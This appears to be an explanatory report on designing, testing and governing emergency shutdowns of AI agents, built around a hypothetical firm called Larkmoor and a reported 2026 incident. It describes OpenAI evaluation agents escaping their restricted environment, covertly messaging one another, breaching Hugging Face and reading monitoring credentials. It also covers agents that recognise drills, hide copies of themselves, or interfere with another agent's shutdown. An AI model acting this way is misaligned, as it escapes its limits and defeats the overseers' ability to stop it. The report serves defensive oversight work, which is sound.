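OpenAI wrote its rule after a summer in which staff noticed warning signs and let the work continue. In May 2026, agents in the company's research environment began leaving messages for one another on an internal server and found a way onto the internet, neither of which was supposed to be possible. An internal team observed both in late May, but the leaders who handled the July response still did not know about the message board.

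On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

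The agents used the server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. An investigation the next day led to the first containment, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to the technical report's timeline, agents reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI still did not know it was involved when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July another alert led staff to investigate suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research environment. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials they had found, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*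 that this was how OpenAI discovered that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, criticised OpenAI for letting evaluations continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. In a letter to the company's chief executive, Casar (2026) noted that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through the message board and some 700 took part in the attack. His criticism is fair for June, but in July OpenAI did pause the evaluations for about two days. It restarted them before it understood what the agents had been doing.

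The detection tools had partly worked, since people at OpenAI saw something wrong in May, June and early July. Nobody put the observations together, and no rule called for a halt in response to any of them. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

### Whether the rule would have helped

The clearest example is 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03 UTC but responders did not begin stopping the test runs until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. If the alert had paged staff immediately and they had followed the 30-minute rule, they would have paused the tests by 12:33.

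The June alert is a harder case. The responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing, so the alert was not a false alarm, and a strict reading of the rule would have required a pause. But staff who considered the activity harmless might have called the alert a false alarm and carried on. Larkmoor can avoid this ambiguity by defining a false alarm as an alert where the agent did not do what was reported, or had permission to do it. An opinion that the activity is probably harmless would not make an alert a false alarm.

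OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. It bases this claim on replaying the recorded activity through the new system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI seems to count from an escape on 9 July, although agents had already been on the internet the day before.

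The claim is plausible, because OpenAI did not run these monitors on the July tests. But the company had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the replay is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind. A page also helps only if it leads to a halt, and the staff on call on 27 June decided not to stop despite two weeks' warning.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

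Thirty minutes can be far too long to decide on a shutdown. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, began using new software to send customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician had not installed it on one of the eight servers, where an old, unused function started sending orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

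The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the response in a 2013 order. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error connected with the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff did not act on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to find the fault while the system kept running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the old function then started there too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through such an incident.

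Going back to the previous version of the program, which can feel as safe as stopping it, was another change to a live system, and Knight's engineers had guessed wrong about the cause. Disconnecting all eight servers from the exchanges would have ended the new orders whatever the cause, but Knight would still have had to sell billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake on 5 July, when they repaired the route they knew about and let the agents run again. Larkmoor should therefore allow staff to halt the agent during an alarm, but not to repair it while it is running. Its deadlines should also reflect how fast it is losing money. At Knight's average rate of loss, a 30-minute check would have cost about $300 million.

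### One person to stop, several to restart

Much of the delay in an emergency comes from waiting for people to respond. Suppose Larkmoor pages three people. Each answers within five minutes 80 percent of the time, and each would order a needless halt after 2 percent of false alarms. If they act independently, the number who must agree to a halt greatly affects both the chance of a decision within five minutes and the chance of a needless halt.

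| Who must order the halt | Chance that too few answer in five minutes | Chance of a needless halt after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 20% | 2% |
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Any two of the three | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| All three | 48.8% | Almost zero |

Letting any one of the three stop the agent makes a missed halt much less likely. It also keeps a manager worried about revenue from blocking a halt by withholding consent. The real chance that nobody answers is higher than 0.8 percent, though, because the three people's availability would not be independent. They might all be at the same wedding or rely on the same broken phone network.

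With a single key, one tired, mistaken or malicious person could cut off twenty hospitals, and so could a thief with that person's password, so Larkmoor requires two keys for the hospitals. But if three people hold keys, the table implies that about one such halt in ten would be late. Larkmoor could accept a single key if no second keyholder answers within five minutes. A thief could exploit this by waiting, but the hospitals would have been warned by then, and a needless switch to their fallbacks is usually easier to repair than a missed halt.

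Deciding to restart is different from deciding to halt because there is time to look at evidence, and because people losing money will press for a quick return. Requiring several signatures for a restart means no one has to resist that pressure alone. It also prevents one engineer from reversing a halt because a colleague's alarm looked silly.

Collecting several signatures can be slow, though. At $0.8 million an hour, waiting four hours for somebody on a flight would cost $3.2 million, more than Larkmoor's original two-hour halt, so each signatory needs a deputy. Larkmoor could also have a shorter procedure for alarms that prove false within the first hour, so that hospitals don't lose the agent for days because a clock change set off a false alarm. Two people would confirm the innocent explanation before the agent returns.

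### Protecting people who halt in good faith

A full halt is worthwhile once the chance of danger reaches 2 percent. About 49 out of 50 halts made at that threshold will turn out to have been unnecessary. If Larkmoor judged its engineers by results, it would punish them for correct decisions, and they would learn to wait for more evidence than the rule requires.

Larkmoor should therefore promise in writing that nobody will lose pay or a job over a halt that was reasonable on the evidence at the time. The promise should cover contractors and night staff, who may be the first to notice a problem and the easiest to blame.

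Some managers would object that people take less care when they face no consequences for mistakes, and a false halt costs $2 million. Someone with a grudge could also halt the agent and claim to have acted in good faith. A review after every halt addresses most of these concerns. The reviewers can ask what the person knew, whether there was time to check, and whether the person chose the narrowest halt that would have worked. Larkmoor can still discipline someone who halted the agent for personal gain or ignored clear evidence that the alarm was false.

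Reviewing only the halts would bias staff toward letting the agent run, because they would face awkward questions only after stopping it. Larkmoor should also review a sample of the alarms after which staff did nothing. Reviewing the 27 June decision the following week might have revealed the message board before evaluations resumed.

### Halts that nobody has to order

In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged within 15 minutes that a research model had reached the internet, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Despite this quick response, the run continued for about two and a half hours because staff were unsure whether to stop it (see the section on thresholds). OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier, though this alert may not have been severe enough for the rule to apply.

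OpenAI is trying to depend less on human responders. At the end of August, in reply to questions from Casar and another member of Congress, it said it was building automated shutdown, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. OpenAI also said in August that it was working on a way to end evaluations when the people it pages do not respond quickly.

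Control Room, the company's central approval service, goes some way towards this. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language news report, every frontier training run now has a monitor model that can order Control Room to stop it. This replaces a half-hour of human checking with a 35-second delay, which OpenAI is working to reduce to zero. The company also continually checks for models running outside Control Room.

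Automatic halts work at any hour, and nobody can delay them by arguing. They also suit agents that can do serious damage in minutes. But a monitor that can stop the system alone will halt it on every false alarm, and someone who learns what triggers the monitor can cause a halt on purpose. The monitor may also stop the agent at a bad moment, for example leaving a hospital without bed assignments until a nurse arrives.

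A compromise is to pause automatically and have a person decide whether to continue. For some long-running internal tasks, OpenAI uses a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model carry on if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore does little harm. But the user wants the task finished, so for a serious alarm, Larkmoor should give the decision to someone with no stake in the task.

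Larkmoor could automate halts that are narrow and easy to reverse, such as holding payments, and reserve automatic full halts for signals that a well-behaved agent would almost never produce. In all other cases, software would prepare the halt and people would have until the deadline to cancel it. Staff will need practice to make these decisions calmly, which is one purpose of drills.

### Written conditions for a restart

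OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why a list of completed repairs is not enough to justify a restart. Staff had rebuilt the server, removed exposed credentials and blocked the known route to higher privileges. These repairs to the server did not reduce the agents' tendency to look for another way out.

A restart condition should therefore describe what has to be true of the whole system. Larkmoor might require the following:

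- Investigators can reproduce the fault and show that the repair prevents it. If they cannot find the cause, new limits outside the agent must prevent the same harm.
- The monitors raise an alarm when staff replay the recorded incident, and the stop path halts a test copy of the agent.
- Staff have replaced every exposed password and key, and customers have dealt with the tasks that the halt interrupted.
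- The fallbacks are still running, so that a second halt would do less harm than the first.

Replaying an incident is a practical test because the company already has the records. OpenAI evaluated the monitor that can pause long-running sessions by replaying cases in which a model had acted against its instructions or its users' intentions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But a replay tests only behaviour that has already happened, so Larkmoor should also pay people to attack the repaired system in new ways.

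Restart conditions written before an incident can require the wrong evidence. A rule that investigators must find the cause could keep a useful agent off for months after a fault that never recurs, which is why Larkmoor's first condition has an alternative. The signatories should be able to change a condition, but only in writing and with reasons. Otherwise, they will be tempted to accept slightly weaker evidence each day as losses from the shutdown grow.

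### Who signs off

The engineers who repaired the agent know it best, but they also want to believe that the repair works. Before restarting it, Larkmoor could require signatures from the head of safety, who has no sales target, a representative of the affected customers, and an outside specialist. The customers can check whether the unfinished work has been dealt with and whether they could cope with another halt.

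OpenAI relies mainly on internal review. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's advisory group and board committee may also scrutinise these decisions. Internal reviewers know the systems well, but they depend on the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July, weeks before it began rewriting the team's framework.

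Outside reviewers can be more independent if they get enough access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the July incident, but Casar complained that OpenAI gave them only six days of supervised access. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message board and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

In a separate pilot review in 2026, the two organisations found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If Larkmoor wants an outside specialist's signature to be meaningful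 before a restart, the specialist must be able to test the repair and refuse to sign.

### Returning in stages

Even a well-tested repair may fail in real use, so restoring the agent's tasks in stages is safer. Larkmoor could start with work that a person checks anyway, such as prescriptions that a doctor signs, then restore bed assignments, and leave releasing payments until last.

Larkmoor can calculate how long to watch each stage. If the agent makes errors at a rate q, the chance that it completes n tasks without one is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ q. After n tasks with no errors, Larkmoor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show at that confidence level that fewer than one payment in 1,000 goes to the wrong account, it needs about 3,000 correct payments in a row. This takes five hours at 600 payments an hour, a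 tenth of the usual volume.

Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 payments, or nearly three weeks at the reduced volume, and few banks would wait that long. The calculation also assumes that someone checks every payment promptly and that the agent behaves the same way at low volume as at full volume. A fault that appears only under heavy load, or bad behavior that the agent avoids when it detects a test, would go unnoticed during the staged return. A staged return can quickly reveal common faults, but Larkmoor has to keep its monitors and fallbacks ready for the rare ones.

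OpenAI resumed work in stages in August 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it had stopped its most advanced models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately to decide whether it could safely resume. The largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, while smaller runs produced evidence about the models' behaviour. Safety research was among the first work to move to the more secure systems.

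Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August pause as the first time the company had paused AI development over safety concerns. The pause ended gradually. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

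### How the September pause ended

The stronger controls did not prevent the September incident, after which OpenAI paused training of its most capable models a second time. It restarted training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

This pause and the one in August mainly concerned training and testing, so few people outside the company had reason to demand a quick restart. Anthropic's pause that summer was similar. After discovering that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning work for several weeks. Larkmoor would have hospitals and a bank calling throughout, so it would probably find it harder to keep a pause in place for 11 days.

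Before restarting, OpenAI cut the training systems off from the internet and set teams of AI agents to attack the new defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, reach the live internet and communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says the company repaired these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This test was much more demanding than the one in July because OpenAI looked for new ways out as well as repairing known ones. However, the results come from OpenAI itself.

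On 28 September, three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. The company called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework. It published its detailed account of the new defences, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed and too late for outsiders to influence the decision to restart.

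One restriction from the September pause remains. OpenAI will keep training its frontier models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not explained what those safeguards would be. Without a written condition, OpenAI could lift the restriction too early under commercial pressure, or keep it long after it had stopped being useful. For every restriction that outlasts a halt, Larkmoor should set a test for removing it and a date to run that test.

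## Testing the shutdown before it is needed

Larkmoor now has a contact list, a stop command, several fallbacks and a timetable for using them. Any of these could stop working without anyone noticing, for example if an engineer leaves the company or a software update removes the permission to close the gateway. Tests can find such faults before an emergency. The tests range from phone calls that cost almost nothing to a full shutdown that costs millions of dollars, so it makes sense to start with the cheap ones.

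### From phone calls to a full drill

Larkmoor can begin by ringing everyone on its contact list at three in the morning and having each keyholder log in without sending a command. This finds wrong numbers and expired passwords without disrupting users, but it doesn't show whether the stop command works. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) similarly requires investment firms whose software places orders automatically to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

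In a table-top exercise, people talk through an imagined emergency while an organiser feeds them news. RAND, an American research institute, ran one such scenario four times with different participants, who had to advise the US president. They first faced a massive cyberattack from an unknown source, and learned a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. Repeating the exercise with new people helps to show whether a result depends on who took part. At Larkmoor, a table-top might reveal that two managers each expect the other to phone the hospitals. It would not reveal a broken shutdown command, because nobody runs the commands. People may also decide more readily when no real customer will suffer.

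Staff can also replay the records of a past incident through the monitors and ask whoever is on duty what they would do. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, found that some trading firms tested their software on past periods of market stress and quickly added new ones. Larkmoor has few incidents of its own, but it could reconstruct incidents at other companies, such as the alert that OpenAI's staff dismissed on 27 June 2026. A replay tests detection and judgement but not the halt itself, because a recording does not react when someone stops it. Users lose nothing, provided that Larkmoor protects any personal data in the records.

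To test the halt, Larkmoor can build a copy of the whole system, with imaginary patients and payments, and stop it halfway through its work. Staff can repeat this hundreds of times without affecting users. They can also break things on purpose, for example by disabling the credential service to see whether the network cut still works. The tests don't cover anything staff didn't know to copy, such as a hospital's homemade program that relies on the agent.

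The copy should contain several agents working together. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders a team of agents to stop, then checks that they have ceased all activity and lost access to its systems. Some evidence suggests that single-agent tests would miss problems. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes experiments by Knecht, Schaller and colleagues on whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown. Across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3 percent of multi-agent runs and 8.4 percent of control runs. These were laboratory tests, so the rates may be very different in ordinary use.

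A test on live traffic shows whether real customers can cope without the agent. Larkmoor could halt the agent for one software firm or one hospital during working hours, with staff standing by. At the rates in its ledger, two hours would cost an average software firm about $6,000 and an average hospital about $23,000. Larkmoor could also divert 1 percent of the bank's payments to the fallback. That is only 60 payments an hour, and the bank's staff can review 240, so they could pass this test easily and still be overwhelmed by a full halt.

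Chemical plants have the same difficulty with their shutdown valves. Engineers run periodic proof tests to find hidden faults in safety equipment, but closing a valve completely can mean stopping the plant. Operations Engineer, a trade magazine, lists tests that engineers can combine, from moving a valve part of the way while the plant runs to testing its full operation while the plant is off. They may also check that the valve seals tightly and that its supporting systems work. A partial movement shows that the valve is not stuck, but not that it would close fully or stop the flow. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore allows engineers to do separate calculations for different kinds of valve failure.

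To apply the same calculation to Larkmoor, suppose a single stop channel develops 0.1 hidden failures a year, and a monthly partial test can find 60 percent of them. The other 40 percent stay hidden until the yearly full test. Adding the monthly tests reduces the average probability of failure on demand from 5 to about 2.3 percent. Even daily partial tests could not bring it below 2 percent, because they would still miss that 40 percent.

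An unannounced full drill is the most realistic test and the most expensive. According to the ledger, a full halt costs Larkmoor and its customers $0.6 million if it lasts 15 minutes and $2 million if it lasts two hours. The drill shows whether the host, the phone lines and all the fallbacks can cope at the same time. It does not reproduce the fault or attacker that would cause a real emergency, so the agent's software will probably be working normally when the order arrives.

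Hospitals should not be surprised in this way, because a drill could kill a patient. They could instead take turns doing the drill, each on an agreed day and with the right to postpone if the wards are full. Larkmoor would then have to find out separately whether all the hospitals could cope with a shutdown at once, for instance by asking the nursing agency how many people it could send to twenty hospitals on the same night.

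Some cloud companies deliberately cause failures in live services, a practice called fault injection. In 2011, Netflix described how a program called Chaos Monkey switched off its servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. No law required this. Frequent small failures pushed its engineers to build a service that could survive them. Larkmoor could test its fallbacks in much the same way, but its stop path has to meet the opposite standard, because a halt fails if any copy keeps running.

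### What to measure

The table shows invented results from a drill in which Larkmoor halted the bank's agent.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to decision | 15 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Time from decision to the agent's last action | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| Copies missed | 0 of 10 planted copies | 1 of 10 |
| In-flight actions left unsafe | 0 | 7 |
| Urgent payments the fallback handled on time | 100% | 85% |
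| Reversal of the halt | No payment lost or repeated | 2 payments sent twice |

The 20-minute total from alarm to last action would not show that people decided quickly but the software was slow to stop. OpenAI had the reverse problem in September 2026. Within 15 minutes, its monitoring flagged a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI would have had an excellent result in a drill that measured only how fast staff acknowledged the alert.

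Larkmoor should take the time of the last action from the bank's records, not from its own screens. It can't directly count copies that nobody knows about, but it can test how well staff find copies by having a separate team hide ten harmless ones before the drill. If staff find only nine of the ten, they have probably missed some real copies too. The hidden copies need to include some with little traffic, like the checkpoint that OpenAI took until 29 July to find.

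*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes exercises for AI developers that would record how long an intruder stays in the system, including any time before the alarm, how soon staff assess the problem, how many organisations adopt the countermeasures, and how well the company discloses what happened. Customers whose passwords were stolen need that disclosure so they can change them.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets the standard that detection and intervention together must take less time than the AI system needs for any action that affects safety. Larkmoor's agent releases a payment every 0.6 seconds, so no human could decide quickly enough to meet this standard. If a single payment could do unacceptable harm, Larkmoor needs a limit that blocks such a payment before it is released, however well its staff perform in drills.

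If an operator discovers that a dependency blocks a safe shutdown, the same work requires the operator to restore its ability to stop the system before the system continues with safety-relevant actions. This is sensible for most customers, but at a hospital that had just failed its drill, suspending the agent immediately would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. The hospital would have to bring in nurses first, and Larkmoor could then suspend bed assignments until the fallback worked.

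### How many successful trials are enough

One successful drill proves little about reliability. The formula for a staged return, (1 − q)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a stop path with failure rate q works in n independent trials in a row. With a failure rate of 5 percent, the chance of 58 successes in a row is 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1 percent, and the chance of 59 is 4.8 percent. A stop path with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass 59 trials, so after 59 trials without a failure, Larkmoor can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent.

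| Failure rate claimed, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Larkmoor could not get this evidence from full drills. One successful drill supports only a failure rate below 95 percent, and ten successful yearly drills support a rate below 26 percent. Supporting the earlier estimate of a 1.3 percent failure rate, for a stop path with two ways to cut the agent off, would take 229 trials without a failure. Larkmoor could run that many on a copy in a few nights. It could then use its rare full drills to look for problems that the copy cannot show, rather than to measure reliability.

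Engineers should count a failed trial, even though they will be tempted to dismiss it as a fluke. If they repair the cause, they can reasonably start a new count for the repaired stop path, but they should publish the failure alongside the new count. Otherwise, a company could keep restarting the count until it had 59 successes in a row, and nobody outside the company would know how many attempts that took.

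### Easy trials and recognisable tests

The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble the emergency. Suppose Larkmoor's stop command fails once in 1,000 attempts on a quiet network and three times in ten on an overloaded one, and that one emergency in five overloads the network. The failure rate in real emergencies is then about 6 percent. But if Larkmoor runs all its trials on a quiet network, it has a 74 percent chance of completing 299 without a failure and claiming a rate below 1 percent.

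More trials on quiet mornings would not correct the mistake, but ten trials on an overloaded network would have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one failure. Larkmoor should therefore vary the conditions that might break the stop path, such as the load, the time of day, the staff on duty and which other services are down. The EU's rule for trading firms covers load. Once a year, a firm must check that its systems and controls can withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades it handled in the previous six months. If the bank's busiest hour in that period had 8,000 payments, the equivalent test for Larkmoor would be to halt a copy that was processing 16,000 an hour.

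A shutdown test is also weaker evidence if the system can tell it from a real emergency. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then, so the results were a poor guide to emissions on the road. An AI agent might similarly stop at once in a drill but behave differently when it believed the order was real. Agents can act on knowing that they are being tested. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a 'kill switch'* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to their own evaluation.

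Suppose Larkmoor's agent recognises nine drills in ten and always cooperates in those. Of 299 successful drills, only about 30 would then be evidence of how it behaves in an emergency, and Larkmoor wouldn't know which 30. Even if it did, 30 successes are only enough to suggest that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. An agent that recognised every drill could pass them all without providing any evidence of how it would behave in an emergency.

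Whether the agent thinks a halt is a test matters less when the halt doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A bank's computer rejects a cancelled credential either way. But an agent that expects a real halt might still prepare for it by hiding a copy of itself or creating another credential.

Larkmoor can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by using the emergency stop for routine work. Staff already have to stop the agent for every planned update. If they always used the emergency command for this, they would regularly test it on the live system with little extra disruption, and the agent would have fewer clues for telling a drill from maintenance or a real halt. Planned halts would still be easier than an emergency, because staff would have chosen a quiet hour and finished the urgent tasks first.

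### Yearly tests and changes to the system

Even good evidence applies only to the system that Larkmoor tested. In February 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published non-binding guidance for trading firms, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It lists changes to the kill switch's logic, alert triggers, outside suppliers and machine-learning components as reasons to consider testing again. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested. Larkmoor might alter its model or a prompt every week, so it should repeat the tests on the copy after each change and limit how many small changes it makes before another live test.

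The EU rule requires a trading firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on any or all of the markets it uses. To cancel selectively, the firm must know which program, trader or client was responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that the firm may use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, but that one decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset. A drill can test this fairly easily, and Larkmoor's managers would fail it if they had to make five separate decisions to halt the bank's agent.

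Firms must also be able to shut down their trading software without disrupting the market, and must review and test these arrangements every year, which covers more of the problem than testing the button alone. An AI company would have a harder task, because an agent may already have changed records in many places, and those changes are harder to undo than an order that nobody has accepted. Even in trading, the kill function does not reverse completed trades, so using it would still have left Knight Capital with the shares it had already bought.

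### What AI companies have published

No AI company appears to have published the results of a drill in 2025 or 2026 in which it halted a live system. The publicly known exercises are discussions. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on the industry's private preparations for a disaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios involve rogue AI damaging services such as banking, communications and power, and the companies also discuss how to educate Congress afterwards. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Such discussions may help managers agree on who would decide, but they don't show outsiders whether the company could carry out the decision.

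The real halts of 2026 are more informative, because nobody chose easy conditions for them. But they mainly show how companies stopped research and testing, and there are too few to support a claim about reliability. A company could learn more by testing its own rules. For example, OpenAI could test its 30-minute rule by sending staff a realistic alert at a random hour each month, then publish how often the activity stopped in time.

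### Who checks the results

The people who built a stop path have reasons to test it gently. EU trading firms assess themselves every year, but senior management must approve the report, and the internal audit department, where there is one, must audit it. The FCA reviewed ten firms and found that these checks do not always produce a thorough assessment. Some firms had not addressed parts of the rule, and some tested their software against too few market conditions. Others hired external auditors, who often recommended improvements that the firms then tracked. The published findings don't cover tests of the kill function, so readers can't tell from them how well the firms' switches work.

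Outside assessors need to look at more than whether a test took place. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has a rating scale that covers whether a company has tested its procedures for returning to an earlier version and defined people's roles. A company might truthfully claim to have done both after one table-top exercise. An assessor could learn much more by choosing the date of a drill, hiding the planted copies and checking the customers' records. California's governor has ordered a study of shutdown mechanisms whose effectiveness outsiders would keep verifying.

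The security researcher Gary McGraw doubts that evaluators placed inside AI companies would be independent. In The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), he compares them to cult members reporting on their own cult. He would prefer companies to disclose how they build and test their systems. Disclosure would let many experts judge the evidence, but a full description of a stop path would also help anyone trying to disable it. Larkmoor could publish the number of trials, the conditions and every failure, and show the technical details only to an assessor.

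Customers can do some of the checking themselves. Under ESMA's 2026 guidance, a trading firm should be able to suspend a supplier's software without the supplier's consent or help. The bank could test this by revoking the agent's access to its payment system one evening without involving Larkmoor. The result would not depend on Larkmoor's honesty, though the test would cover only the bank.

### When a drill causes the emergency

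A realistic drill can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent. In April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until backup generators started. They had disabled some of the reactor's protective systems and allowed it to become unstable. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a flaw in the control rods briefly increased the reactor's power, and the reactor exploded.

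Computer networks can also fail during a test. On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers sent a command to assess the capacity of the network connecting its data centres. The command disconnected the whole network, and a bug kept the company's checking tool from blocking it. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unavailable for about six hours, and the failure also disabled many of the internal tools engineers normally used to investigate outages. The company said that earlier drills, in which it switched off entire regions, helped it restart safely, but that it had never rehearsed losing this network.

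The EU rule avoids such accidents by requiring firms to keep their yearly stress tests from affecting live trading. Netflix accepts the risk to find faults that appear only in the real service. Larkmoor can compare the two approaches by estimating what a drill might find. Suppose a hidden fault raises the chance that the stop path fails from 1 to 20 percent, and would go unnoticed for a year without a drill. With one emergency every two years and $100 million at stake in each, the fault costs $9.5 million on average. A 15-minute full drill costs $0.6 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than about a 6 percent chance of revealing such a fault.

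If the drill also has a 2 percent chance of causing a day-long outage, which would cost $19.6 million, the break-even point rises to about 10 percent. Running cheaper tests first raises it further, because they find many of the faults before the drill can. A full drill is therefore hard to justify for a company that has not yet checked its phone numbers, and may be easier to justify after a major change to the system. The calculation leaves out the danger to patients, so the hospitals need separate drills.

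Larkmoor can reduce the risk by drilling one part of the system before the whole, and by confirming that the restart works on a copy before stopping anything live. It should leave all other safety equipment on. One person who takes no part in the drill should watch for real trouble and have the power to end the drill. Staff also need an agreed phrase that means "this is not a drill", because a real fault may appear during a drill, when everyone has a reason to ignore the alarm.

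## When a government orders the shutdown

Larkmoor's plan covers halts that the company or its customers choose. A government could also order one, and Larkmoor would then have to stop the agent even if its own thresholds didn't call for it. As of December 2026, the European Commission can take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market under a law written for the purpose. The United States has no such law. Officials there used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* puts the resulting shutdown at nineteen days. Congress and California are considering several proposals for a dedicated power, but there is no report that any has become law.

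### What European law requires and allows

The EU's AI Act deals with shutdown in two articles. Article 14 gives users, not government officials, the means to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and emergency medical triage. A company that supplies such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar and bring it to a halt in a safe state.

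Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 might cover only part of Larkmoor's business in Europe. Assigning beds to emergency patients could count as triage, which is on the Act's high-risk list. But the list exempts software that detects financial fraud, so Article 14 probably would not cover the agent that releases a bank's payments.

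Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The formal term is "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reports that the Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026. The public doesn't know whether the Commission has used it, because its AI Office, which supervises these models, publishes nothing about such cases.

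The power suits a dispute about a product better than an emergency. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue with the provider, which would take too long if an agent were emptying bank accounts. A withdrawal also affects only the European market. It is unsettled whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI describes the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion as one of these.

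### The AI Kill Switch Act

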